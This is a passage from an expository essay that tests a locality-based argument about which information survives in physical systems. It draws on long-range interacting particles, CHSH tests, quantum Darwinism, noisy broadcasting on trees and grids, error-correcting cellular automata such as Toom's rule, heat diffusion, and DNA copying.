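Most everyday objects are too small for this to matter, because the gravity between their parts is negligible compared with their chemical bonds. It does matter for objects like stars, star clusters and galaxies, and laboratory systems with other long-range forces can behave in similar ways.

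### Same energy, different outcomes

The failure is easiest to see in a model that physicists use to study long-range forces. N particles move around a ring, and every pair attracts. The total energy is

H = Σ pₖ²/2 + (1/2N) Σ [1 − cos(θₖ − θⱼ)],

where θₖ is a particle's angle and pₖ its momentum. A number m, called the magnetization, measures clustering. It is 0 when the particles are spread evenly around the ring and 1 when they are all in one place.

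A gas with short-range forces reaches an equilibrium that depends only on conserved quantities such as its energy. Large systems with long-range forces instead reach long-lived states, which Teles, Pakter and Levin (2025) studied in *Mixing and Ergodicity in Systems with Long-Range Interactions*. They started the particles evenly spread and found that the energy per particle below which this spread becomes unstable depends on the initial distribution of velocities. The threshold is 7/12, or about 0.583, if all velocities up to some maximum are equally common, and 13/20, or 0.65, if the distribution is a parabola, with slow particles more common than fast ones. Simulations with 200,000 particles, repeated from 10,000 random starts, showed the transitions close to these values.

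At an energy of 0.62, particles that start with the parabolic distribution form a cluster, while particles that start with the uniform one stay spread out. Both starts have the same number of particles, the same total energy and the same average kinetic energy of 0.12 per particle. In true equilibrium at this energy, the particles would be clustered, with m about 0.45 and an average kinetic energy of about 0.22. The usual short list of conserved quantities correctly predicts this equilibrium, but not what an observer will find during the very long time before the particles reach it.

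Teles and colleagues found that, near the threshold for the uniform distribution, random starts drawn from the same distribution could end up either clustered or spread out, so even knowing the starting distribution is not enough to predict the outcome.

Step 3 fails here. In a large system, each particle responds almost entirely to the smooth average force from all the others, and the random jolts that would erase the initial details are very weak. Step 4 still holds, because the equation for this smooth motion conserves infinitely many quantities. As a result, step 5 is much weaker than it was for a box of gas. Teles and colleagues can predict the long-lived states accurately without adjusting any parameters, but away from the threshold their prediction needs the starting distribution, which is a whole curve rather than two or three numbers, though still far less information than the position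 and velocity of every particle.

The evenly spread states last longer as the number of particles, N, grows. Campa and colleagues reported a lifetime proportional to N^1.7, but the larger simulations in *Scaling of the dynamics of homogeneous states of one-dimensional long-range interacting systems* (2013) gave N², so a system with ten times as many particles would take a hundred times as long to reach equilibrium. *Kinetic theory of one-dimensional homogeneous long-range interacting systems with an arbitrary potential* (2020) proves that the time never grows faster than N² in systems of this type. For star systems in three dimensions, the corresponding time grows roughly as N/ln N. For a galaxy of 10¹¹ stars, the usual estimate is about 400 million times as long as a star takes to cross the galaxy, which is far longer than the age of the universe.

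Not every long-range model behaves this way. *On the dynamical and statistical properties of a quartic mean-field Hamiltonian model* (2026) finds no separate long-lived state in its model, where the velocities always approach the usual bell curve. But they approach it more slowly as N grows, again because the random part of the forces weakens. To an observer with limited time, a sufficiently slow approach looks much like a long-lived state.

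Long-range forces can also create a simple summary. *Long-range interacting systems are locally non-interacting* (2024) shows that in some quantum systems with very long-range forces, small regions behave as if their parts did not interact and moved in a shared average field. On the ring, each particle is affected by the others only through the two components of the magnetization. Someone who knew the history of those two numbers could treat the particles as nearly independent, although every particle acts directly on every other. But predicting how the two numbers will change still requires the distribution of positions and velocities.

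## Quantum entanglement and redundant records in the environment

Including fields in each layer makes gravity and electric forces local again. Entangled particles are harder to accommodate because adding classical variables to the layers doesn't help. Two particles are *entangled* if their joint quantum state can't be built from a separate state for each. John Bell proved in 1964 that measurements on them can be correlated in ways that no model with local classical causes reproduces.

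### The CHSH test

The standard test is named after Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. A source sends one particle of each pair to a laboratory on the left and the other to a laboratory on the right. In each laboratory, an experimenter picks setting 0 or 1 at random and gets an outcome of plus or minus. A round is a success if the outcomes match, unless both experimenters picked setting 1, in which case the outcomes must differ.

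Suppose each pair leaves the source with fixed instructions for every setting. If left 0 matches right 0, left 1 matches right 0, and left 0 matches right 1, then left 1 must match right 1, which counts as a failure. So no set of instructions can succeed for more than three of the four combinations. Random instructions only average over such sets, so for local classical models the average success rate over the four combinations, p, is at most 0.75. Physicists usually report the score 4(2p − 1), which is at most 2 for these models.

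Quantum theory allows a higher score. For a suitable entangled pair of spins, the outcomes match with probability cos²(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the two measurement directions. Suppose the left spin is measured at 0° or 90° and the right spin at 45° or −45°. In three of the four combinations, the directions are 45° apart and the outcomes match 85.4 percent of the time, while in the fourth they are 135° apart and the outcomes differ 85.4 percent of the time. The score is 4(2 × 0.854 − 1), or about 2.83.

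Wood and Spekkens (2012), in *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations*, express the classical assumption as a causal graph. The outcomes are A and B, the settings are S and T, and λ is everything the particles have in common from their source. Each outcome depends only on λ and its own setting, so

P(A,B|S,T,λ) = P(A|S,λ) × P(B|T,λ).

This is the same kind of independence that a Markov blanket provides. If two newspapers match, we can find a suitable λ by tracing them back to the printing press, but no suitable λ exists for particles that score above 2.

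In the real experiment, the left setting makes no difference to how often each outcome occurs on the right. If we add an arrow to the graph so that the left setting influences the right outcome faster than light, something has to hide that influence. Suppose the right outcome depends on whether the left setting equals a hidden random bit. The influence is invisible only if the bit is exactly 50/50. If it is 51/49, changing the left setting shifts the probabilities on the right by two percentage points, which is enough to send messages.

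Wood and Spekkens call this kind of exact balance fine-tuning. They find it is also necessary if a hidden cause controls the experimenters' choices, or if causes act backwards in time without forming loops. One reply is that a physical process might produce the balance. In Antony Valentini's version of the de Broglie–Bohm theory, which has faster-than-light influences, the balance is a kind of equilibrium, but systems slightly out of equilibrium could in principle send signals faster than light.

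Their analysis also bears on step 1, the claim that the causal graph has no long arrows. They compare the CHSH test with another experiment on nearly the same particles, which does have a local classical explanation. In both experiments, the same variables are independent of each other. A method that infers causes only from a list of these independences can't distinguish the two experiments, because they differ in the strength of their correlations.

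### What survives of locality

If two particles are entangled, with one inside a shell and the other outside, no classical record of the shell or of the past can make the two sides independent for every choice of measurement. The classical factorization behind steps 1 and 2 therefore fails. Chen and Rouzé proved that approximate blankets exist for quantum systems in equilibrium, but these blankets rely on the shell's quantum state instead of a classical record.

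But nobody can use entanglement to send a message. The experimenter on the right gets plus half the time whatever happens on the left, so the right outcome alone carries zero bits about the left setting. The two experimenters can see the correlation only by comparing their results, which have to travel in the ordinary way. So information about what someone does to a system must still pass outwards through the layers.

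The amount of shared information isn't unusual either. For any one combination of settings in the CHSH test, the two outcomes share about 0.40 bits, while particles with identical classical instructions could share a full bit. But classical models can't reproduce how the correlation changes with the settings.

### How one object leaves many records

Entanglement also provides an argument for step 6, the claim that the surviving information is the same wherever one reads it. The physicist Wojciech Zurek developed this argument as *quantum Darwinism*. *Quantum Darwinism* (2009) starts from the fact that observers rarely examine an object directly and instead intercept a small part of its surroundings, such as the light it scatters. *Objective properties from subjective quantum states* treats a property as objective if many observers can each learn it this way without disturbing the object.

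A very small model has an object with two states, 0 and 1, and an environment of four fragments that all start in state 0. The object starts in a *superposition*, written c₀|0⟩ + c₁|1⟩, where the squared sizes of c₀ and c₁ give the probabilities of finding 0 or 1. Each fragment then interacts with the object and flips if the object is in state 1. The result is

c₀|00000⟩ + c₁|11111⟩.

Anyone who looks at one fragment now learns whether the object is in state 0 or 1, and someone who looks at a different fragment gets the same answer. The interaction has also made the superposition impossible to detect by measuring the object alone, an effect called *decoherence*. States 0 and 1 are the object's *pointer states*, the ones that the interaction copies without changing.

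If 0 and 1 are equally likely, any one, two or three fragments share exactly 1 bit with the object. All four together share 2 bits. The extra bit concerns the superposition, and only someone who controls the whole environment can access it. A graph of shared information against the number of fragments is therefore flat for most of its length, and physicists treat this plateau as a sign of redundancy. The *redundancy* is the number of separate fragments that each hold nearly all the available information. In this example, it is four.

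Riedel and Zurek (2010), in *Quantum Darwinism in an Everyday Environment*, calculated the redundancy for a small sphere in a superposition of two positions, lit from one direction by a glowing body such as the Sun. If τ is the time the light takes to destroy the superposition, then after a much longer time t the number of copies is

R = (t/τ) / ln[1/(2δ ln 2)],

where δ is the share of the information that a fragment may lack. The standard chosen for a good copy matters little. Tightening δ from 10 percent to 1 percent only cuts the number of copies by slightly more than half. Riedel and Zurek conclude that after a microsecond in sunlight, the light scattered from a dust grain one micrometre wide contains about 100 million copies of its position.

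That number is a rough extrapolation, because the formula assumes a wavelength much longer than the object, and visible light has a wavelength of about half a micrometre. Riedel and Zurek also found that perfectly uniform light from all directions leaves no redundant copies, although it destroys the superposition just as effectively. The photons record the position in their directions, which are already completely random. Such light is very unusual, but the environment can also scramble its records until no local observer can read them, as *Quantum Theory of the Classical* (2022) points out. Decoherence alone therefore doesn't guarantee that observers can find anything out.

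### What holds for any interaction

The dust calculation depends on how light scatters. In *Generic emergence of classical features in quantum Darwinism*, Brandão, Piani and Horodecki (2013) prove a result that holds for any interaction between an object and its environment. They assume that the object has a finite number d of distinguishable states and starts out uncorrelated with the n fragments of its environment. Nearly every fragment then ends up in almost the same state as if someone had measured the object and prepared the fragment according to the result. The measurement is the same for all these fragments, so one observer can't learn about the object's position from one of them while another observer learns about an incompatible quantity from another.

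The theorem doesn't guarantee that observers learn anything. If the interaction scrambles the object's state at random across the environment, any fragment smaller than half the environment contains almost no information about that state. Brandão and colleagues therefore distinguish agreement about which quantity is recorded from agreement about its value. The first holds in general, but they prove the second only with the added assumption that each observer's fragment reveals the value almost without error. Whether that assumption holds depends on the interactions found in nature.

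Qi and Ranard (2020), in *Emergent classicality in general multipartite states and channels*, strengthen the theorem by limiting the number of exceptions. For single fragments, the number is at most

2d⁶ ln(d) / ε²,

where ε is the permitted error. An error of 0.1 means that even the best test could distinguish the real process from the measure-and-prepare one only 52.5 percent of the time. For a two-state object and this error, the limit is about 8,900 fragments, however large the environment. With 10¹⁵ fragments, the earlier theorem could leave out about a trillion.

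The proof uses the same kind of counting as the Telephone Theorem. A two-state object can share at most 2 bits of information with its surroundings. If you collect fragments one at a time, always choosing the one that adds the most information, at most 2,000 of them can each add a thousandth of a bit or more. Eventually, no remaining fragment reveals much about the object that you couldn't already have learned by measuring the ones you have. Qi and Ranard call the collected fragments a *quantum Markov blanket*. Unlike the shells in step 2, these fragments need not surround the object or lie near it.

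The limit grows quickly with the size of the object. Ten two-state parts have 1,024 joint states, which puts the limit at about 1.6 × 10²¹ fragments. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing in practice about a complete description of any object large enough to see.

### Laboratory tests

*Observation of Quantum Darwinism and the Origin of Classicality with Superconducting Circuits* (Zhu, Salice and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the tests described here. The experiment used twelve superconducting qubits, which are controllable two-state circuits, with two as the object and ten as the environment. Each environment qubit interacted with the object through a gate with randomly chosen settings, so it recorded the object imperfectly.

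The team then measured the environment and worked out the state of the object for each result. These states were widely scattered with two environment qubits but clustered around the two pointer states with ten. The curve of shared information for this version comes from a numerical calculation. In a separate run with nine qubits, the team measured the shared information directly. One qubit was the object, four were its environment, and the other four disturbed the environment.

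*Roads to objectivity* (2020) lists earlier tests with a photonic simulator and with nitrogen-vacancy centres, which are defects in diamond. Zhu and colleagues consider the earlier evidence limited because it used special starting states or only a few parts of the environment.

In the 2025 test, the experimenters programmed the interactions that do the copying. The results are good evidence that such interactions lead observers to agree, as quantum theory predicts, but they give no evidence of how common such interactions are outside the laboratory.

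### Records of the past

Strasberg (2026) argues in *Redundant Records of the Past* that redundant records are rare. If the object and the fragments of its environment each have two states, perfect quantum Darwinism requires an almost unique form of interaction. Most complicated systems instead exchange energy until they reach thermal equilibrium, which erases the match between the object's present state and its surroundings. He concludes that quantum Darwinism and the approach to equilibrium can't both be typical.

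His remedy is to ask about the object's past state. In the four-fragment model, if something resets the object to a standard state after the copying, the fragments no longer reveal anything about its present state, but they still record its earlier one. Strasberg finds the same in a more realistic model, where an oscillator starts in a superposition of two opposite swings and loses its energy to 1,000 smaller oscillators. Even after it has come to rest, the smaller oscillators record which way it was swinging.

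This fits everyday observation, since we always see objects as they were when the light left them. It also covers records that form without steady copying. Strasberg cites an estimate that between one in 16,000 and one in 80 million *Tyrannosaurus rex* individuals left a recoverable fossil. Observers can still agree about the species, because the few surviving bones hold much of the same information.

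### Records as natural latents

The pointer state in the four-fragment model is an exact natural latent if observers check whether each fragment is 0 or 1. Any fragment determines it, and the fragments are independent once you know it. Redundancy doesn't guarantee this independence. *Classical branches and entanglement structure in the wavefunction of cosmological fluctuations* (2017) describes a state in which every part records the same fact, but neighbouring parts are also entangled in ways that this fact doesn't explain.

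Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In another of Strasberg's examples, all the fragments match one another perfectly, but there is a small probability that they all record the original event incorrectly. If that probability is one percent, any number of observers will agree, but they will all be wrong one time in a hundred. The information they share is a natural latent of the fragments, whether or not it is correct.

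Jess Riedel described the connection to Wentworth's work in a comment on the 2023 review by Chan, Lang and Jenner. He tries to define the *branches* of a quantum state, such as the all-0 and all-1 parts of the state above, by looking for variables that have left records in many separate regions of space. He thought Qi and Ranard's blankets play a role very similar to that of the Markov blankets in Wentworth's theory. He was familiar with the problem the reviewers raised, that the results depend on the choice of variables, because it also affects the definition of branches.

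### Who divides the world into fragments?

The four-fragment model shows how serious this dependence is. We can describe each fragment by whether it matches the object, instead of by its own state. After the copying, all four answers are "yes" whether the object is in state 0 or 1. In these variables the object is still in its original superposition, and the environment contains no record of it. This change of description reduces the redundancy from four to zero without changing the physical state.

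Quantum theory permits both descriptions. Strasberg takes the division into parts as given, for instance by locality. *The Objective Past of a Quantum Universe* (2013) similarly relies on "natural subsystems". Brandão and colleagues offer a partial reply, because their theorem holds whichever subsystem one treats as the object, but it still requires a list of subsystems to choose from.

Riedel's reply is to define the parts by their location in space. In his comment he proposed that the branches should stay the same if someone changes the description of each patch of space separately, but not if the change mixes distant patches. This rules out the "does it match?" variables whenever the fragments have moved away from the object, because each variable combines the states of two separate places. He had already used this approach in *Classical branch structure from spatial redundancy in a many-body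 wavefunction* (2016).

We still have to choose a size for the patches of space. According to *Emergence of outcomes in quantum mechanics* (2019), Riedel's definition includes an explicit length scale, and it isn't clear whether he can remove it. The choice can determine whether there are any records at all. Suppose a row of coins stores a yes-or-no fact many times, once in each pair of neighbouring coins. The first coin in a pair is random, and the second matches it for "yes" and differs from it for "no". A patch that covers a pair contains the fact, but a single coin carries no information about it, so there are no records if each patch is one coin wide.

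Another approach is to derive the division into subsystems from the laws of motion. *Wavefunction branches demand a definition!* (2025) cites one such attempt, Sean Carroll and Ashmeet Singh's *Quantum Mereology*, which looks for subsystems that behave almost classically. If that worked in general, locality might be a result instead of a premise. For now, Riedel's answer is closest to the locality argument, and it adds spatial locality as a premise of the quantum version too.

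### Agreement without brevity

Quantum Darwinism supports step 6 better than step 5. The dust grain's record is short, just one bit, because Riedel and Zurek allowed the grain only two positions. Zhu and colleagues begin with two people who read the same page using different photons. The light carries every letter to both, so the redundant information is the entire text, as it was for two copies of the same book.

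Someone could measure a single spin along any of infinitely many directions, but the theorems show that widely available records can only reflect one fixed measurement. This restricts the kind of fact that observers can share, but it doesn't limit the number of such facts.

Redundancy also doesn't determine which facts matter to people. The light from a tossed coin on a table records the scratches on its face as many times as it records which side is up, but only the side settles a bet on the toss. Strasberg treats relevance to people as a logically separate question and points out that the eye can't use some records. In the calculation for very small objects, each photon stores its information in a tiny shift of phase that human vision can't detect. Larger objects also leave records in brightness and colour, which people can see.

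In his comment, Riedel also argued that some variables are useful because they predict their own future, as Shalizi and Moore require of a macrostate. Another commenter thought Wentworth was deliberately using a different criterion.

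## Does noise erase everything that is not conserved?

Many observers can read the same record only if the record outlasts the noise around it. According to steps 3 and 4 of the locality argument, noise and chaos degrade the information the layers carry until only conserved information is left. The data-processing inequality alone can't establish this, because it allows processing steps that lose no information. A stronger version gives the minimum information that a noisy step must lose.

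### When a step has to lose information

Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, survey results of the form

I(U;Y) ≤ η I(U;X),

where X goes into a noisy step, Y comes out, and U is any source that affects Y only through X. The number η depends only on the step. If η is 0.9, the step destroys at least a tenth of whatever information about the source was left. For a bit that flips with probability p, η = (1 − 2p)². A flip rate of one in a hundred gives 0.96, which is why the fragile bit in the telephone message lost half of its remaining information about every 17 steps.

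For a step with finitely many inputs and outputs, η is below 1 exactly when every two inputs have some possible output in common. A typist who sometimes hits a neighbouring key fails this condition, because the keys around A and the keys around L don't overlap. A reader can always tell which of the two the typist meant. A line of such typists can therefore pass on one bit forever, even though every keystroke is noisy, if they use only those two letters. Errors don't build up as long as each typist retypes anything near A as A and anything near L as L.

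The guaranteed loss also shrinks as layers get larger. Polyanskiy and Wu consider a network in which each noisy part disappears at random with probability 1 − η. The share of the information that crosses the network is at most the chance that an unbroken path remains. If a bit flips with probability 0.1, η is 0.64, so a single bit loses at least 36 percent of its information at each step. Ten such bits side by side give ten paths, and the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.36¹⁰, or about 0.99996. The bound then allows the ten bits together to lose as little as about 0.004 percent of their information per step.

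### How copying beats noise

The branching strings kept some information about the original length forever, although every cut added an error. Evans, Kenyon and colleagues (2000), in *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model*, found exactly when this works for a single bit. In the simplest case, a source passes a random bit to b copies, each of which passes it to b more, and so on. Each act of copying flips the bit with probability p. Someone then reads all the copies at level n and guesses the source. If

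b(1 − 2p)² > 1,

the guess stays better than chance by a fixed margin, however deep the level. If the left-hand side is below 1, the guess becomes worthless as n grows. The threshold is a flip rate of about 0.146 for two copies, 0.34 for ten and 0.45 for a hundred.

One direction follows from adding up the information. A copy at level n carries at most (1 − 2p)²ⁿ bits about the source, and there are bⁿ copies. Evans and colleagues prove that the copies together carry no more than the sum of what each carries, which is at most [b(1 − 2p)²]ⁿ bits. With b = 2 and a flip rate of p = 0.2, the bound is 0.72ⁿ, so the more than one million copies at level 20 together carry at most 0.0014 bits.

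A majority vote is enough for the other direction. At a flip rate of 0.1, a single copy at level 20 carries less than 0.00014 bits, but Evans and colleagues' lower bound guarantees a correct guess at least 71.9 percent of the time at every level.

Longer messages can survive more noise. Suppose each copy is faithful with probability λ and otherwise random. With two copies per node, λ must exceed 0.71 for a bit to survive, but only 0.5 for a word from a sufficiently large vocabulary. *Robust Reconstruction on Trees with a Growing Alphabet* (2026) cites and extends this second result. Two distant copies that show the same rare word probably both inherited it, so a reader can pick out the faithful ones. The 2026 paper proves that as the vocabulary and the depth of the tree grow together, a reader who sees the last level only through further noise can do as well as one who sees it clearly.

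### The same noise on a grid

A tree that doubles at every level soon outgrows ordinary space, because it has about 10³⁰ branches after 100 doublings, while the number of places at a given distance grows only as the square of the distance. *Broadcasting on Two-Dimensional Regular Grids* (Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy, 2020) studies a grid that grows more slowly, with k + 1 nodes in layer k. Each node sends its bit to two nodes in the next layer, and a node that receives two noisy bits combines them by a fixed rule.

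The grid has 2ᵏ paths from the source to layer k, as many as the binary tree, so the same upper bound applies and no rule can preserve the bit above a flip rate of 0.146. Below that rate the layouts differ. Makur and colleagues conjecture that the grid loses the bit at any positive flip rate, whatever rule the nodes share. They prove this for AND, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and for XOR, which outputs 1 if the inputs differ. For AND, they compare two grids with opposite sources and the same noise, and show that eventually an entire layer is identical in both.

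They leave open the case of NAND, which outputs the opposite of AND, though computer calculations at flip rates from 0.0001 to 0.2 support the conjecture. They had already shown that if each node takes its two inputs from random places in the previous layer, NAND gates can preserve the bit at flip rates below about 0.089, even when the number of nodes per layer grows only as the logarithm of k. If the conjecture is right, the same gates with the same noise lose the bit on a grid, even though the grid has many more nodes.

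Errors on such a grid can form long runs of wrong bits. At the edge of a run, a node's left and right neighbors have different values, and the node has no way to determine which side is wrong.

### Sheets that keep a bit

Adding a dimension solves this problem. In a *cellular automaton*, cells on a lattice update their states by a fixed local rule. A sheet of cells can store one bit by starting with all cells at 0 or all at 1. Under Toom's rule, each cell takes the majority state among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour.

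Suppose noise creates a square island of 1s in a sheet of 0s. The cell at the island's north-east corner has two 0s among its three votes, so it flips back to 0. This exposes the cells next to it, and the erosion moves diagonally across the island. A ten-by-ten island disappears in 19 steps. Andrei Toom proved that an infinite sheet with weak enough noise keeps its stored bit forever.

Whether a majority rule keeps its bit depends on the shape of the neighbourhood. If each cell instead votes with all four neighbours, the corner cell of a square island of 1s has three 1s among its five votes, so the square stays. Noise that favours 1s can then make the square grow until it fills the sheet. In *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata*, Pajouheshgar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) prove that when all cells update together, a local majority rule of this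 kind withstands both noise and bias exactly when its neighbourhood looks different after a half turn. In their simulations, one rule with a lopsided five-cell neighbourhood kept its bit until random values replaced about 26 percent of updates, compared with about 14 percent for Toom's rule.

They also trained small neural networks to find other rules, and 37 of 1,000 runs produced a reliable memory. One of these rules works only with noise, because a moderate amount of the right kind of noise breaks up small islands of errors that would otherwise freeze in place. Rules picked at random almost never keep a bit, which supports step 3 as a description of systems that have not been designed or selected.

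Toom's theorem assumes that all cells update at the same moment, which is unrealistic for a large physical system. *Squeezing codes* (2025) introduced rules that correct errors differently. In one of them, 1s first spread one cell sideways, and then every 1 with a 0 directly above or below it becomes 0. An island of 1s ten cells high disappears after five rounds, however wide it is. *Renormalization for Robust Memory without Synchronization* (Chakraborty and Lee, 2026) proves that this rule still works when each cell updates at random times, even if the noise favours one value. An ordinary Ising magnet lacks this protection, since any fixed outside field, however weak, aligns the magnet with the field in a time that stops growing with the magnet's size.

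A bit can survive noise even in one dimension, but the only known way to do this with a uniform rule is extremely complicated. Gács, in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*, groups the cells into blocks, and each block acts as one cell of a more reliable automaton. Those cells form larger blocks in turn, without end. A block fails only if at least two separate errors hit it, so an error rate of one in a thousand becomes roughly one in a million at the next level and one in a trillion at the one after.

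These methods can protect more than a single bit. *Quasicrystalline Gibbs states in 4-dimensional lattice-gas models with finite-range interactions* (2025) describes how Gács and John Reif replaced every cell of a one-dimensional automaton with a sheet of copies and used Toom's rule to correct each sheet. The resulting automaton runs any one-dimensional program reliably under weak noise. *Quantum Memory and Autonomous Computation in Two Dimensions* (2026) uses layers of similar correction to protect quantum information.

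Any finite automaton of this kind eventually loses its memory, because enough errors will occur at once, but this can take an extremely long time. The formula that Pajouheshgar and colleagues fitted to their lopsided rule gives a sheet 100 cells wide, at half the threshold noise, a chance of about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁰ of losing its bit within 500 steps.

The bit in Toom's sheet counts as conserved information in step 4 only because, on an infinite sheet, later snapshots carry practically as much of it as earlier ones. It is not a conserved quantity in the physicist's usual sense, since no law fixes the number of 1s and every cell sometimes makes errors. Step 4 is still true, but we can't predict what will survive from conservation laws alone. We also need to know how the parts are connected and whether they correct errors.

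### What error correction costs

Correcting an error turns several different states into the same one, so a reversible rule cannot do it. *Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything* (Taati, 2021) shows what happens as a result. Noise adds entropy to every block of cells, and a reversible rule can only move that entropy around. If each bit flips with probability 0.01 per step, the noise closes at least two percent of the gap between a block's entropy and its maximum at every step, and a large block loses comparatively little entropy through its edges. The block therefore soon looks like pure noise. Doubling the block's width extends its memory by only a fixed number of steps, whereas doubling the width of Toom's sheet roughly squares the sheet's lifetime.

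The basic laws of physics are reversible, so a physical memory has to push its errors into its surroundings, usually as heat. Gács points out that this limits the size of a three-dimensional memory. Every cell gives off heat at a steady rate, so the total grows with the volume, but the heat can leave only through the surface.

### Why conserved quantities last in matter

A block of copper has no supply of energy for correcting errors, so most of its microscopic details disappear quickly. If a laser pulse heats the metal's electrons but not its atoms, collisions remove the temperature difference in roughly a trillionth of a second. The size of the heated area hardly affects this time, because the electrons and atoms that exchange energy are already in the same place.

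Energy is different because it is conserved. As in the row of a hundred cubicles, the patterns that last longest are smooth waves of temperature. The height of such a wave shrinks at the rate

D k²,

where D measures how fast heat spreads through the material and k is 2π divided by the wavelength. Halving the wavelength makes the temperature slope twice as steep and halves the distance the heat has to travel, so the wave fades four times as fast. Physicists call such slow patterns in conserved quantities *hydrodynamic modes*.

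For copper, D is about 1.15 × 10⁻⁴ square metres per second. A wave one centimetre long shrinks to 37 percent of its height in about 0.02 seconds. A one-metre wave takes about 220 seconds, and a 10,000-kilometre wave would take about 700 million years.

A temperature pattern is lost once it fades to the level of the noise. In an insulated one-kilogram copper bar a metre long, random thermal motion causes temperature fluctuations of about 10⁻¹⁰ degrees at room temperature. A one-degree wave shrinks to that level after about 23 of its decay times. If every pattern along the bar starts at about one degree, about 140 are still above the noise after one second, 14 after a hundred seconds and two after an hour, and only the average temperature is left after six hours.

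This gives step 5 better support than an appeal to experience, at least for matter close to equilibrium. Whatever the initial details were, the number of surviving patterns falls in inverse proportion to the square root of time. A conserved density keeps its large-scale patterns long after it has lost its small ones, so "conserved" is a matter of degree at finite times.

But letters engraved in the same bar would last far longer than any of its heat patterns, although their shape is not a conserved quantity. To fill in a groove, atoms have to break away from their neighbours, which takes energy. An atom that vibrates 10¹³ times a second at room temperature crosses an energy barrier of one electronvolt about once every two hours, but a barrier of two electronvolts only about once in ten trillion years. So a solid can store arbitrary detail for a long time without error correction.

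### How chaos amplifies small differences

In a gas, chaos greatly amplifies the effect of outside disturbances. Suppose someone ten metres from a box of air takes a one-metre step towards it. Their gravity pulls slightly harder on nearer molecules than on farther ones, and the step changes this difference. For two molecules 70 nanometres apart and about to collide, the change shifts their relative position by about 2 × 10⁻³⁹ metres before they meet.

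Each collision multiplies the shift by about 200. After 13 collisions, which take about two billionths of a second, the shift is larger than a molecule, so molecules start to hit ones they would otherwise have missed. The calculation treats molecules as classical balls. Real molecules have quantum uncertainties far larger than the initial shift, so their paths become unpredictable even sooner.

Nobody can track every small disturbance to a gas, such as a nearby footstep, so nobody can predict where its molecules will go or work out where they started, but the gas's temperature stays predictable.

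Chaos can also make small details visible. In a system that deletes the first binary digit of a number at each step, someone who writes down the leading digit every time will eventually know the starting number to any desired precision.

### Starlight

Light carries detailed pictures across long distances. The Hubble Space Telescope can make out more than 100 million separate stars in the Andromeda galaxy, whose light takes about 2.5 million years to reach us. According to Wentworth, this light passes through many layers, rather than skipping them in a single jump, and loses almost no information at each.

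If we draw a layer at every light-second, the light crosses about 80 trillion of them. For even half of the information in the picture to survive, the average loss per layer must be less than one part in 100 trillion.

This reply saves step 4 but not step 5. In empty space, nearly every photon keeps its direction and energy, so the number of conserved quantities grows with the number of photons. Inside a star, matter keeps absorbing and scattering the light, so energy from the core takes tens of thousands of years or more to get out. The light that leaves the surface shows almost nothing about the core beyond its total power. Fog similarly removes most of the detail from the view of a street over a few dozen metres. A short summary therefore describes what gets through fog well, but it is a poor description of what gets through clear air.

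### DNA and books

The genes for the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, are recognizably similar in all known forms of cellular life after more than three billion years. No conservation law protects their sequence. The enzymes that copy DNA insert about one wrong letter in 100,000, and proofreading and repair reduce this to about one in a billion or fewer. Over 100,000 rounds of copying, errors would change about 63 percent of the letters at least once without correction, and about 0.01 percent with it. Natural selection then removes many of the harmful changes that remain.

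Books last in much the same way. Ink stays in place because of energy barriers, people make new copies before the old ones fall apart, and editors compare manuscripts to find the mistakes. Evans and colleagues note that biologists similarly use their tree model, with flips representing mutations, to infer the traits of an extinct ancestor from those of its living descendants.

DNA and books fit the Telephone Theorem well, since each generation of copies nearly determines the content of the next. They also fit step 6, because anyone can read the same text from any good copy. A defender of the locality argument can point this out, but doing so gives up the idea that physics selects a few quantities. The same physical laws would preserve a different novel just as well, and the surviving text can be as long as the copyists can manage.

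### Messages that come back

When someone forgets a phone number and looks it up in a notebook, the information was never lost, because the notebook held it all along. The same is true of another person's memory. If Ben forgets a number and asks Ann for it again, every layer in between must include Ann as well as Ben.

If information about a source seems to increase from one layer to the next, the earlier layer must have left out something that held the additional information. Sometimes that is the source itself. If surveyors lose their record of a mountain's height, they can measure it again because the mountain is still there, so every layer between the two measurements should include the mountain.

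In the same way, noise repeatedly flips each cell in Toom's sheet, and its neighbours restore it a moment later. The sheet keeps the bit throughout, even though individual cells lose it.

Real blankets can therefore be very large. A blanket around a conversation has to include everyone who overheard it, any recording of it, and any other physical trace from which someone could recover the words. The Telephone Theorem applies to these complete layers, but people usually observe something closer to Ben's memory or a single cell.

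## Where the probabilities come from

The locality argument depends throughout on a probability distribution over microstates, because you can't define entropy, mutual information, a Markov blanket or a natural latent without one. Local laws don't supply this distribution. Newton's laws determine where a billiard ball will go from a given starting state, but not how likely each starting state is.

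Someone who knows the position and velocity of every atom in the steel gear gives the actual microstate a probability of 1 and every other microstate 0, so for them the gear and all its parts have zero entropy. Two parts can't share more information than either contains, so they share none. The parts are trivially independent, and their only natural latent is a constant. The gear still turns as one piece, but this person can't learn anything about one tooth by looking at another.

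### A reversible rule with eight states

A different problem arises if the laws are deterministic and reversible, as Newton's are. The complete state at any later time then determines the complete state at the start, so no information about the start is lost.

A system of three binary digits, a, b and c, shows this. At each step, a takes the value of b, b takes the value of c, and c becomes 0 if the old a and b were equal and 1 if they differed. The state 000 never changes, and the other seven states form a cycle. No two states lead to the same state, so you can run the rule backwards.

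Now suppose an observer sees only the first digit. The table shows how many bits this digit carries about its own starting value, a.

| Step | State, if it starts as 100 | Bits about a, if all eight starts are equally likely | Bits about a, if b and c are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 001 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 010 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 101 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 011 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 111 | 0 | 1 |
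| 6 | 110 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 100 | 1 | 1 |

The complete state carries all the information about the start at every step, so the Telephone Theorem is trivially true if the layers are snapshots of the whole system. An observer loses information only when they see just part of the system, and how much they lose depends on what they already know. For example, the first digit at step 3 is 0 if a and b were equal and 1 if they differed, so it reveals a only to someone who knows b.

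The lost digit returns at step 7. Under a similar rule for 100 digits, a lost digit can take about 10³⁰ steps to return, so an observer with limited time could treat the loss as permanent.

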